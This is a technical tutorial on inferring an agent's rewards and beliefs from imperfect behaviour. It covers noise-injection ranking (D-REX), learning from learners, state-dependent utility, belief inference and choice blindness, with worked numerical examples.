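Human labels lose their advantage when none of the options is close to what the person wants. One of DITTO's developers wrote four example emails and also labelled 500 pairs of answers from the original model. Training on the 500 labels didn't bring the model close to the examples' style, whereas DITTO's automatic comparisons with the four emails did. Even when the model first trained on the emails and then produced the pairs, it needed more than 500 labels to match DITTO. The test involved only one person, but a plausible explanation is that choosing the better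 of two generic emails gives little information about how someone would have written their own.

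## What if the agent is far from optimal?

Standard IRL assumes that the agent's behaviour is the best available under its own objective, or close to it. Comparing the agent's policy with noisy copies requires only the much weaker assumption that noise makes the policy worse. Suppose a robot can take the main road, Elm Street or the canal path, which are worth 10, 6 and 0 to it, and it always takes Elm Street. Choosing at random would be worth 5.33 on average, so the robot's policy is better than all its noisy versions even though it isn't optimal. Assuming that Elm Street is the robot's favourite would rule out its true values, whereas the weaker assumption implies only that Elm Street is worth at least the average of the other two routes, which is true because 6 is more than 5.

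If the robot always took the canal path, however, random choices would be an improvement and the assumed ordering would be backwards.

### When does noise lower performance?

In an appendix to the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues work out how noise affects the number of mistakes. Let $q$ be the probability that a policy picks the best of $n$ actions. With probability $\varepsilon$, noise replaces the policy's action with a random one, which is wrong with probability $(n-1)/n$. The overall probability of a wrong action is therefore

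$$P(\text{wrong}) = (1-q)(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This rises with $\varepsilon$ only if $q$ is greater than $1/n$, so the policy has to choose the best action more often than chance. The table shows two policies, each with four possible actions.

| Probability of the best action | Errors without noise | Errors with half noise | Errors with full noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 57.5% | 75% |
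| 0.2 | 80% | 77.5% | 75% |

For the less accurate policy, every assumed ranking is backwards. Brown and colleagues then assume that $n$ is large, which simplifies the formula to $1 - q(1-\varepsilon)$. This rises with noise for any $q$ above zero, so the condition disappears. The simplified formula predicts that the less accurate policy's errors will rise from 80% to 100%, but they actually fall to 75%.

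Even if noise causes more errors on average, a noisy run can contain fewer of them by luck. With $q = 0.6$ and four actions, a run of 1,000 steps contains about 400 errors without noise and 418 with 5% noise. The noisier run has fewer errors in roughly one pair out of five. With 30% noise, the average rises to 505 errors, and the noisier run has fewer errors in only about one pair in a million. That supports D-REX's practice of dropping pairs with similar noise levels.

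The derivation counts errors, but the observer's claim is about returns. To connect the two, Brown and colleagues assume that all errors are equally harmful and that $q$ is the same in every state. Suppose a robot turns correctly at nine corners, where a wrong turn loses it a minute, but always turns wrong at a tenth, where a wrong turn loses it an hour. It makes one error per trip and loses 60 minutes. If it turned at random, it would make 7.5 errors on average but lose only 51.75 minutes, because it would sometimes get the tenth corner right.

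They also assume that each state has only one best action. If two of the four actions are tied for best, a random choice is right half the time, so noise increases errors only if the policy is right more than half the time.

Finally, the derivation treats states as independent, although a mistake in one can affect everything that follows. In the Atari game Breakout, the player has to launch a new ball after missing one, and a cloned policy without noise may never do so. For this reason, Brown and colleagues used at least 2% noise in the Atari games. A little noise can also help a delivery robot that chooses correctly almost everywhere but gets stuck at an unfamiliar barrier. Suppose one of its four moves gets it past the barrier, and it makes that move only by chance. Without noise it would stay stuck, but with noise level $\varepsilon$ it needs $4/\varepsilon$ steps on average, which is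 200 steps with 2% noise and 16 with 25%.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes can compound. Their upper bound on the resulting damage grows with the noise level, but this doesn't show that the damage itself grows.

The earlier formula for slight noise gives a condition that needs none of these simplifications. Averaged over the states the agent visits, its own action must be worth more than a random one. This is a weak requirement, but an observer can't check it without knowing the reward. Brown and colleagues used the true scores to confirm that noise made their cloned policies perform worse.

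### Slips and habits

Random slips usually do little harm to the inference. If a driver takes the best turn 40% of the time and each of three others 20% of the time, a copy that always takes the driver's most common turn will always be right. Brown and colleagues note that a cloned policy can slightly outperform a demonstrator whose mistakes are spread evenly. Habitual mistakes don't average out. If a robot takes Elm Street on every trip because of a steering fault, its copy will too.

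Comparisons with noisy versions of the policy then make the habit look like a preference. Suppose the observer starts out considering the three routes equally likely to be the robot's favourite, and treats their values as independent draws from the same symmetric distribution. Learning that the robot's policy beats its noisy versions raises the probability that Elm Street is the favourite from 1/3 to 2/3, and lowers the probability of the true favourite, the main road, from 1/3 to 1/6. The policy really is better than its noisy versions, but learning this moves the observer away from the truth. Other noise levels give the same inequality, so they can't correct the error. Replacing single actions makes it worse if the observer assumes that every replacement lowers the return, because the observer then concludes that the main road is worse than Elm Street, which rules out the truth.

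Human judgements have the same weakness. Independent labelling errors average out, but a bias in one direction can create a preference where there was none. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines biases that depend on the rater's condition, and gives an example of one that shifts an even split to 53%. Under Luce's rule with $\beta = 1$, a reward model that fits these labels exactly gives the favoured answer a reward 0.12 higher.

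*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) warns that if a bias repeatedly keeps someone from choosing an option they prefer, an observer may conclude that they don't prefer it. Its algorithm instead infers preferences together with biases such as temptation. For example, someone might buy a pastry whenever they pass a bakery, but take a longer way home to avoid passing it. Treating the purchases as a simple preference for pastries leaves the longer walk unexplained. People who were shown the same behaviour drew conclusions similar to the algorithm's.

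A simpler remedy is to estimate how random the person's choices are instead of assuming a value for $\beta$. In simulations of biased people, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that this improved the rewards learned from comparisons. But lowering $\beta$ only makes the observer less confident. If the robot habitually takes the wrong route, the observer will still infer that it prefers that route.

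The damage a bias does depends on the task. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found that assuming an optimal demonstrator worked badly when the demonstrator's actions contained any noise. The researchers suggest that the assumption can otherwise work well because a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best location still reveals where it is. For example, a robot that always takes a detour may mislead an observer about Elm Street, but the observer can still learn the customer's address from where the robot ends up.

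*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the model of the agent can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Suppose one robot takes the harbour road once in a thousand trips and another takes it once in a million. Their behaviour is almost identical, but under Luce's rule with $\beta = 1$, the inferred value of the harbour road relative to the usual one differs by $\log 1000$, or about 6.9. The paper also shows that under some assumptions the error should be small on average.

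### Agents that are still learning

If the robot later switches from Elm Street to the main road, the observer has reason to think that Elm Street was a mistake. When an agent is learning, the observer can therefore use its earlier policies as the inferior ones instead of creating them by adding noise.

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume that each new policy has a higher return than the one before. On its own, each such ordering gives only one half-space. They get much more from a specific model of learning, in which the agent evaluates each action under its old policy $\pi_1$ and then chooses by a form of Luce's rule:

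$$\pi_2(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)/\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how random the choices are, and $Q^{\pi_1}$ includes a bonus for later randomness. Suppose a robot used to turn left and right equally often, and after one update turns left 80% of the time. With $\alpha = 1$, turning left was worth $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ more than turning right under its old policy. Subtracting the value of what happened afterwards leaves the immediate reward:

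$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi_2(a \mid s) + \alpha\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1(\cdot \mid s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot \mid s'))\big] + \text{shaping}$$

The KL divergence measures how much the agent's choices in the next state have changed. Two successive policies are thus enough to determine the reward up to shaping, if the observer also knows the environment, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$.

In a small grid world, the learner's initial random policy scored −19.7 and its first improved policy scored 0.72. The observer used these two policies to recover a reward whose optimal policy scored 5.68, the highest possible score. Jacq and colleagues then gave the observer only recorded runs and the wrong value of $\alpha$. When the learner followed the assumed rule, it scored 4.18 and the observer scored 4.68. When the learner used Q-learning instead, it scored 3.99 and the observer scored 3.65.

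The method also worked in three of four simulated robot tasks, where the observer improved on the learner's first observed policy by 40–54% more than the learner did. In Hopper, the observer performed worse than the learner's first observed policy. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the robot fell over so often early in training that the observer wrongly inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding.

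Real learners also have setbacks. The gradient-based method of Ramponi and colleagues allows for this, because it requires only that each update follow the gradient:

$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = \alpha_t \sum_i w_i \nabla \mu_i(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ lists the policy's parameters and $\alpha_t$ is now the learning rate. The observer looks for the weights that best explain all the updates together.

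The earlier robot, whose route takes $27/v$ minutes and $v^2$ units of battery at speed $v$, shows how informative the size of an update can be. Suppose it increases its speed by 0.095 when driving at 2, and by 0.0364 when driving at 2.5. If a minute is worth $w$ units of battery, the gradients at these speeds are $6.75w - 4$ and $4.32w - 5$. With a constant learning rate, the updates have the same ratio as the gradients:

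$$\frac{6.75w - 4}{4.32w - 5} = \frac{0.095}{0.0364} = 2.61$$

The solution is $w = 2$, the true value, even though the robot is still well below its best speed of 3. If we knew only that each new speed was better than the last, we could infer only that a minute is worth at least 1.18.

An observer who doesn't know the learning rates can estimate them together with the weights, but then can't determine the scale of the reward, because doubling the weights and halving the rates leaves the predicted updates unchanged. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) makes the stronger assumption that the learning rate is known and small.

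Ramponi and colleagues compared their method with two others in Hopper and in Reacher, where a robot arm moves to a target. Their method found a useful reward in both tasks, though the new agent learned slowly in Reacher. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed in Hopper, and T-REX, which ranked the learner's runs by time, failed in Reacher. However, Ramponi and colleagues gave their method a short list of relevant features, such as distance to the target, while the other two learned a reward with a neural network. This help may partly explain their method's better results.

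A learner can even reveal preferences that an agent that has finished learning would not. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) describes a machine with two buttons that deliver apples and bananas. If both buttons deliver either fruit with equal probability, someone who knows this has no reason to favour one button, so their choices don't reveal which fruit they prefer. But suppose a beginner presses the left button and gets an apple. With rewards of 1 for the fruit they like and −1 for the other, and $\beta = 2$, they press it again 88% of the time if they like apples and 12% if they like bananas. Seeing them repeat the choice once raises the probability that they like apples from 50% to 88%.

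The observer has to know that the agent is learning. In a grid world with 25 possible rewards, Giles and Chan tested an observer that treated a learning agent's policy as fixed. After 181 runs, it gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%. Early runs misled the observer most, which supports the common practice of letting people train before recording them. An observer that modelled the agent as learning usually did well even with the wrong settings for the learning process.

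### What does a learner reveal in the long run?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can learn without knowing the agent's exact method of learning. They first consider a *no-regret learner*, whose average shortfall against the best fixed policy goes to zero:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(R_{\max} - R(a_t)\big) \leq f(T), \qquad \frac{f(T)}{T} \to 0$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the reward of the best action, and the agent faces the same choice every time. For example, if $f(T) = \sqrt{T}$, a robot can lose at most 100 over 10,000 trips, or 0.01 per trip.

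An observer can always predict that the robot's last action is the best one. Each prediction after the first then loses only what the robot lost on its previous trip. With rewards between 0 and 1, the predictions lose at most $1 + f(T)$ in total, where the 1 covers the initial guess.

The values of actions the agent doesn't take can remain unknown forever. A robot that always takes the main road has no regret whether the other routes are worthless or just as good. Any guess about the value of those routes is far from the truth in at least one of these cases. Knowing that random turns make the robot strictly worse off would rule out an exact tie, but the difference between the routes could still be tiny.

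Abdel Sadek and colleagues also study a learner whose estimates of the rewards converge to the true ones and who chooses by Luce's rule. If the observer sets the sum of the rewards to zero, the estimate for each action is

$$\hat R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log p(a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} \log p(b)\Big)$$

where $p(a)$ is how often the learner has chosen $a$ so far. With $\beta = 1$ and frequencies of 70%, 20% and 10%, the estimates are 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. Early choices distort the frequencies, but their influence fades as the learner improves. The limit on the error is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest action, so an action that the agent takes 1% of the time multiplies it by 100.

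| What the observer wants to know | No-regret learner | Learner that converges to Luce's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Conjectured |
| How often an agent following Luce's rule would take each action | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| The value of every action | Impossible in general | Possible |

The results in the table also apply when the agent moves between states, although the observer then learns each action's long-term value instead of its immediate reward. An accurate estimate of every value also identifies a nearly best action and predicts how often the agent would take each one, so the only unproved part of the two conjectures is a guarantee that doesn't get worse when some actions are rare.

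Neither kind of learner has permanent habits. If we rescale the robot's rewards to run from 0 to 1, it loses 0.4 per trip by always taking Elm Street, or 4,000 over 10,000 trips, so it isn't a no-regret learner. An observer who applied the copying rule to the robot would predict Elm Street forever. Luce's rule is also unrealistic because, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, an agent would need to know the true values exactly to make each mistake with exactly the right frequency.

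### Several imperfect demonstrators

Other agents with the same objective can also help, especially if the observer knows roughly how good they are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti et al., 2024) combines one optimal agent with others whose maximum shortfall $\xi$ is known. Suppose an experienced robot turns left at a junction, and an apprentice turns right but is known to lose at most 0.2 by doing so. The experienced robot's choice shows that left is at least as good as right, and the apprentice's shows that left is better by at most 0.2, an upper limit that an ordering alone never provides.

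The apprentice adds information only where it behaves differently from the expert. The limit is also looser for actions the apprentice rarely takes. If it turns right 10% of the time, the same total shortfall of 0.2 would allow a loss of up to 2 per right turn. Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the set of possible rewards can therefore take much more data when the apprentices act randomly.

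*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* removes the need for an optimal agent. The observer keeps every reward under which each demonstrator falls short of the best policy by no more than the limit stated for that demonstrator. In one experiment, a grid of 400 squares contained 20 shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew about only one of them. Under the learned reward, the truly optimal policy fell 0.389 short of the best return with one demonstrator and 0.043 short with all 20. The shortfall for maximum entropy IRL barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method favours rewards that make the combined behaviour probable, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignore any given shortcut.

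Rankings don't help when demonstrators are good at different things and none is better overall. The same work also proves that ranking methods such as T-REX and D-REX can keep a fixed error even when some mixture of the demonstrators is almost optimal. Comparison with bad behaviour is still useful for choosing among the rewards that fit, and the researchers pick the one that puts the demonstrators furthest above a much worse policy, such as acting at random.

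The observer needs some basis for setting the stated limits. A limit that is too strict can rule out the true reward, and one that is too loose rules out very little. The researchers suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results, but an observer who doesn't know the objective may have no way to check them. For example, a racing team could estimate a driver's shortfall from lap times, but only because it already knows that the driver is trying to go fast.

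## What if the agent is wrong about how well its policy works?

An agent can also choose badly because it misjudges its options. A racing driver who only wants a short lap time may still take a slow line through a corner because they believe it is the fastest. An agent is *miscalibrated* if its estimates of how well its policies perform are systematically wrong. Like the robot with the out-of-date map in the first section, such an agent can mislead an observer who assumes that the policy it chose has the higher return.

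Suppose a delivery robot takes either an ordinary parcel or an urgent one each morning. If it takes the ordinary parcel, it always delivers it, which is worth $s$ to the robot. The urgent parcel is worth $g$ if it arrives on time and nothing if it is late. The robot believes the urgent parcel will arrive on time with probability 0.9, but the true probability is 0.4.

The robot takes the urgent parcel, which shows that $0.9g \geq s$, so $g$ is at least $1.11s$. An observer who has measured the true odds, and assumes that the robot knows them, would conclude that $0.4g \geq s$, so $g$ is at least $2.5s$. If $g$ is really $1.5s$, the observer has ruled out the robot's actual values. The robot also made the wrong choice by those values, because the urgent parcel is worth only $0.6s$ on average.

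In terms of feature counts, the robot's choice and the observer's inference are

$$w \cdot \big(\hat\mu(\pi) - \hat\mu(\pi')\big) \geq 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad w \cdot \big(\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi')\big) \geq 0$$

where $\hat\mu$ lists the feature counts the robot expects and $\mu$ lists the true ones. Each choice still cuts the space of weights in half, but the observer makes the cut in the wrong place.

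Watching for longer doesn't help. Suppose $s = 2$, $g = 3$ and the robot follows Luce's rule with $\beta = 1$. It compares 2.7 with 2 and takes the urgent parcel on 67% of mornings. An observer who knows $s$ and $\beta$ but uses the true odds will become increasingly certain that $g$ is 6.75.

Some false beliefs do less damage. If the robot thought its odds were 0.4 when they were really 0.9, and still took the urgent parcel, the observer would conclude only that $g \geq 1.11s$. This is true, but weaker than the robot's choice justifies. The observer risks a false conclusion when the robot's beliefs make the chosen option look better, compared with the rejected one, than it really is.

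False beliefs can also reverse the orderings an observer assumes. If the overconfident robot picked its parcels at random, its average return would rise from $0.6s$ to $0.8s$.

### Choices reveal only the product of belief and value

The robot's choices depend on the probability it assigns to arriving on time multiplied by what arriving on time is worth. Many pairs of numbers have the same product:

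| Believed chance of being on time | Value of being on time | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $1.5s$ | $1.35s$ |
| 0.5 | $2.7s$ | $1.35s$ |
| 0.4 | $3.375s$ | $1.35s$ |

An observer could work out the product exactly by offering the robot many alternatives to the urgent parcel, but would still not know either factor.

A common way to measure someone's beliefs is to offer them bets. Suppose we offer the robot a unit of battery charge if the parcel arrives on time, or the same unit if a spinner lands on red. If the robot is indifferent when red has a probability of 0.9, we conclude that it believes it has a 90% chance of being on time. But this assumes that the robot values the charge equally whether the parcel is on time or late. If it believes it has a 90% chance of being on time but values charge twice as much when it is late, it will be indifferent when red has a probability of $0.9/(0.9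 + 0.1 \times 2)$, or about 0.82, and we will underestimate its confidence.

Economists call this problem *state-dependent utility*. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, mention insurance for life, health and heirlooms as examples where the value of a prize depends on what has happened. They also report Kenneth Arrow's claim that observation can't uniquely separate tastes from beliefs in such cases. The reason is that for any other probabilities $q$ that are never zero,

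$$\sum_{s} p(s)\,u(x,s) = \sum_{s} q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)\,u(x,s)}{q(s)}\right]$$

where $s$ now stands for a state of the world. A person with beliefs $p$ and utilities $u$ therefore makes exactly the same choices as a person with beliefs $q$ and the utilities in the square brackets.

Karni and Schmeidler address this by adding a second ranking, of outcomes with stated odds. Their example is a football fan who must decide whether to watch a match in the stadium or on television without knowing if it will rain. We could also ask how the fan would rank these options given a 15% chance of rain. The stated odds replace the fan's own beliefs, so the answers depend only on the utilities. If the two rankings agree about options that differ in a single state, we can combine them to find the beliefs. For example, if the robot would be indifferent between the ordinary parcel and an urgent one with a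 stated 67% chance of being on time, then $g$ is $1.5s$. Dividing the product, $1.35s$, by $g$ gives the robot's belief, 0.9.

The method also requires the fan to compare sitting in the stadium in the rain with watching at home while the sun shines. Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is hard to imagine anyone facing this choice in real life.

*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) requires only the person's preferences under one hypothetical set of probabilities. But *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that the researcher must choose this set arbitrarily, so the method doesn't guarantee a unique answer. With some further work, the 1980 approach does guarantee one, and *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises that approach.

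Another remedy, which Jacques Dreze explored in 1961, is to use situations where people can influence what happens. Someone who cancels a flight in bad weather and travels by land changes their own chance of surviving the trip, which reveals how much they care about surviving. Dreze and Rustichini conclude in a survey that choices don't identify beliefs when people have no such influence, which leaves hypothetical preferences as the alternative.

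Influence is less helpful if we don't know how much influence the agent thinks it has. If the robot spends extra battery to drive faster, we learn that it values the battery less than $g$ times the improvement it expects in its odds. This is again the product of a value ($g$) and a belief (the expected improvement). Baccelli argues that any complete solution to state-dependent utility needs preferences that extend beyond choices. An observer could ask the agent about these preferences, but its answers may be biased too.

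### Errors that average out

Estimates can be wrong on each occasion without being wrong on average, and economists have a method that tolerates such errors. Pakes (2008), in *Theory and Empirical Work on Imperfectly Competitive Markets*, discusses estimators based on *moment inequalities*, which require the agent's choices to be better than the alternatives only on average. In the notation used here, the condition is roughly

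$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot (\phi_i - \phi_i') \geq 0$$

where $\phi_i$ lists the features that the agent's choice produced on occasion $i$, and $\phi_i'$ lists those that the alternative would have produced.

A researcher who averages the outcomes of the agent's actual choices doesn't need to know what the agent knew. Suppose the roads are clear on two days out of seven. The robot's chance of being on time is 0.9 on those days and 0.2 on the others, or 0.4 overall. The robot checks the traffic and takes the urgent parcel only when the roads are clear. A researcher who knows nothing about the traffic and uses the overall odds would again conclude that $g \geq 2.5s$. But a researcher who averages the results for only the urgent parcels the robot *accepted* would find that 90% arrived on time, which gives the correct bound, $g \geq 1.11s$.

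The errors have to average out over the choices the agent actually made, which is a stricter condition than averaging out over all its estimates. Suppose the true odds are always 0.6, and the robot's estimate is 0.9 on half the days and 0.3 on the rest, so its estimates are right on average. It takes the urgent parcel only on days when its estimate is 0.9, but only 60% of those parcels arrive on time. The observer therefore concludes that $g \geq 1.67s$, which rules out the true value of $g$.

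Averaging doesn't help with the original robot, which always believes its urgent parcels have a 0.9 chance of arriving on time when the true chance is 0.4. Delivering more parcels doesn't shrink this error, so a larger sample only makes the wrong bound more precise.

Experience may remove some systematic errors. Pakes and Robin Lee simulated seven banks choosing how many cash machines to run after their costs changed. The banks had to learn their new costs, and they predicted their rivals' choices from the rivals' past choices. Every simulation settled at a point where no bank that knew its average costs could gain by changing its number of machines. But different ways of learning led to different outcomes, and Pakes notes that there is little evidence about how real firms learn.

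### When the observer is the one missing information

The robot that checks the traffic knows more than the observer does, so someone who sees only the overall odds can't distinguish it from a robot with false beliefs. An observer can distinguish them by their success rates on the urgent parcels they accept, which are 90% for the informed robot and 40% for the overconfident one. But observers often have no record of outcomes, or can't compare the outcomes without already knowing what the agent values.

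*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records leave out blood pressure, standard IRL may conclude that B is better and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time, when an equally good explanation is that every patient got the right treatment. Under Luce's rule with $\beta = 1$, B would seem better by $\log 3$, or 1.10, for every patient.

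Their method assumes that the experts chose well and estimates how much information the records would have to be missing. It first fits one reward function $\bar r$ to all the recorded decisions. It then freezes this reward and adds adjustments for each patient or run $n$:

$$r_n(x,a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \kappa(x,\mu_k)\, z_{n,k,a}$$

Here $x$ is the recorded information, and $\kappa$ is close to 1 near the point $\mu_k$ and shrinks toward 0 with distance, so each adjustment $z_{n,k,a}$ changes the reward for action $a$ only near $\mu_k$. A penalty keeps the adjustments small. Their average total size measures how much may be missing.

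Benac and colleagues tested this on simulated agents whose turns depended on hidden information. The size was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined one turn, 1.1 when one fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts each determined one turn. The size therefore rose with the amount of missing information rather than the number of decisions it affected. In a simulator of cancer treatment, the size rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition.

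They also studied real decisions about low blood pressure in intensive care. With only the time recorded, the size was 13.66. Adding measurements that carry little information about the doctors' decisions hardly changed it (13.56), while adding all the recorded measurements reduced it to 5.63. The method then matched 89% of the doctors' actions, compared with 63% for standard IRL. That improvement is weak evidence because the method fits up to 120 adjustments per patient to the same actions it has to match.

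The size of the adjustments also can't show whether the doctors had extra information. If some doctors wrongly believed that treatment A works better on Mondays, their decisions would need adjustments too. Benac and colleagues assume that doctors have no such false beliefs, and say their explanation suits observers who trust the experts more than the records.

### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

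Another approach infers the agent's beliefs along with its reward. It assigns a probability to each combination of beliefs and reward, and updates these probabilities after each choice.

The observer's conclusion depends heavily on its initial probabilities. Suppose the observer thinks that $g$ is equally likely to be $1.5s$ or $3s$, and that the robot is equally likely to believe its odds are 0.4 or 0.9. The robot takes the urgent parcel. This rules out only one of the four combinations, a belief of 0.4 and a value of $1.5s$, so the probability that $g$ is $1.5s$ falls from 50% to 33%. If the observer had been 90% sure that the robot knew the true odds of 0.4, that probability would have fallen to 9%. If the robot never chooses at random, seeing it make the same choice again changes neither figure.

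The algorithm in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, which can also infer temptation, works this way. In one test, a person takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian café. If the person probably thought the noodle shop was open, the algorithm infers that they like noodles. If they knew it was closed, the route isn't evidence about whether they like noodles, and they may have chosen it to avoid passing a donut shop.

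The researchers asked 40 people to explain this route and 31 others to explain a different one. For both routes, the three kinds of explanation that people found most plausible were also the algorithm's top three, with false beliefs ranked above temptation. In another test, the person ate donuts twice and went to the café once. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people agreed. The margin of error was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. Agreement with human guesses also doesn't show that the guesses are right, and the researchers say that the field needs other ways to evaluate such algorithms.

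Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, avoid some of the ambiguity by learning the beliefs first, from tasks where the observer already knows the reward. They assume that a person follows Luce's rule, with action values based on what the person *thinks* will happen:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

$\hat T$ describes where the person believes each action leads, and $V(s')$ is the value they expect from the next state onwards. Since $R$ is known in these tasks, the observer can look for the $\hat T$ that best explains the actions, and then use it to infer an unknown reward in a new task.

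A single known task isn't enough to identify a person's beliefs about what each button does. If they are trying to reach a particular square, a belief that every button leads straight there would explain whatever they press. Reddy and colleagues use several tasks with different goals. They can also require the person's beliefs to resemble the real environment, by assuming the person thinks each button has the effect of some real action, even if they are wrong about which one.

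Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a simulated person in a grid of 49 squares who had mixed up the controls, for example by pressing "left" when that button moved them down. Standard IRL, which assumed that the person understood the controls, failed to learn the reward, but it succeeded when it used the learned beliefs about the controls. A method that learned the beliefs and the reward at once did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues say their own method could in principle work without known rewards, but that this usually makes it too hard to find the right beliefs.

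They also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander. Players often crashed as if they underestimated gravity, and their actions made more sense for a slower version of the game. The researchers then built an assistant that inferred where a player expected each action to take the spacecraft and steered it there. Players crashed much less often, and their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

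Reddy and colleagues take this as evidence that they learned the players' beliefs accurately. But the assistant also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which could make landing easier whatever the players believed. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people may understand the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. In that case, $\hat T$ would describe how the players plan rather than what they believe.

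Later work allows for more kinds of error. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) separates how an agent turns observations into beliefs from how it turns beliefs into actions, and allows both steps to be biased. The observer chooses which parts of the model to fix and which to learn. For example, the observer can fix the reward and learn how optimistic the agent is, or fix the beliefs and learn the reward.

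People's preferences can be easier to identify when their decisions are more uncertain. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves this for yes-or-no decisions that trade off two kinds of mistake. For example, a doctor who treats patients whenever the risk of disease is above 20% must consider a missed case four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. We could never find this threshold if every patient were certainly ill or certainly healthy.

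But the observer still needs to know the risks as the doctor sees them. If the doctor thinks every risk is twice as high as it is, they will start treating at a true risk of 10%, and an observer who uses the true risks will conclude that a missed case is nine times as bad.

### Beliefs about situations the agent hasn't met

Even an agent with accurate beliefs about its current environment can be unpredictable in a new one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, call an agent *grounded* if it correctly predicts the effects of all its decisions in the environment where we observe it. They assume the agent is grounded and maximises its expected utility, and that the observer can see this utility. They ask which decisions the observer can rule out after the environment changes.

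In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure affects the outcome, and 40% of patients have a blood pressure we can call level 1. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 works for half. Now suppose every patient starts taking another drug that sets their blood pressure to level 1. The AI knows what happens to patients who naturally have that level, but has never seen what happens when a drug causes it in the other 60%.

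| | Successes among the original 40% | Possible successes among the other 60% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 40% | 0 to 60% | 40% to 100% |
| Treatment 0 | 20% | 0 to 60% | 20% to 80% |

The AI might therefore believe that treatment 1 is better by as much as 80 percentage points, or worse by as much as 40. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that fit all the data equally well but lead to opposite treatment choices. The AI's past behaviour doesn't show which model it uses. If more than two thirds of patients had naturally had level 1, with the same success rates, the observer could have ruled out treatment 0.

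Observing an agent that is grounded in several environments narrows these ranges, and errors in the agent's beliefs widen them. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the AI's probabilities to differ from the true ones by up to 0.1, the range of −40 to 80 points widened to −55 to 88. If the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour whether an agent thinks its decisions are fair, meaning that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group.

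These ranges assume that the observer knows what the AI is trying to achieve. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI with its own idea of a healthy patient. If the AI agrees with at least 90% of the successes that the observer records, their bounds allow treatment 1 to be anywhere from 64 points worse to 82 points better in the AI's view. If the observer knows nothing about how the two ideas of health are related, the bounds widen to cover every possible value, from −100 to 100.

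## What happens when an agent is asked to rank its own behaviour?

If an observer can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by watching it, they could instead ask the agent which of two versions of its behaviour it prefers. The answer helps only if the agent already has a preference and reports it accurately. Experiments on people suggest neither is guaranteed.

### People who defend choices they didn't make

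*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment in which 120 people saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 13% of these swaps at the time, and at most 26% counting those they mentioned afterwards. The researchers called this failure to notice *choice blindness*. People explained the swapped choices as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones. Some gave reasons that could not have been behind their original choice, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde.

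The effect also occurs with stronger opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, secretly reversed two statements in a survey that 160 people had just completed. Someone who had agreed with a ban on mass email surveillance, for example, now appeared to have agreed that governments should allow it. People spotted 41% of the reversals immediately. Even when they had given the most extreme rating, they missed nearly a third.

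A swap can also change what people choose next. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people chose twice between the same pairs of faces. Their two choices matched 93.3% of the time without a swap, but only 56.6% after one. If the preference is equally strong in every pair and people follow Luce's rule with $\beta = 1$, the estimated difference in value between the preferred face and the other is about 3.3 without a swap and only about 0.3 after one.

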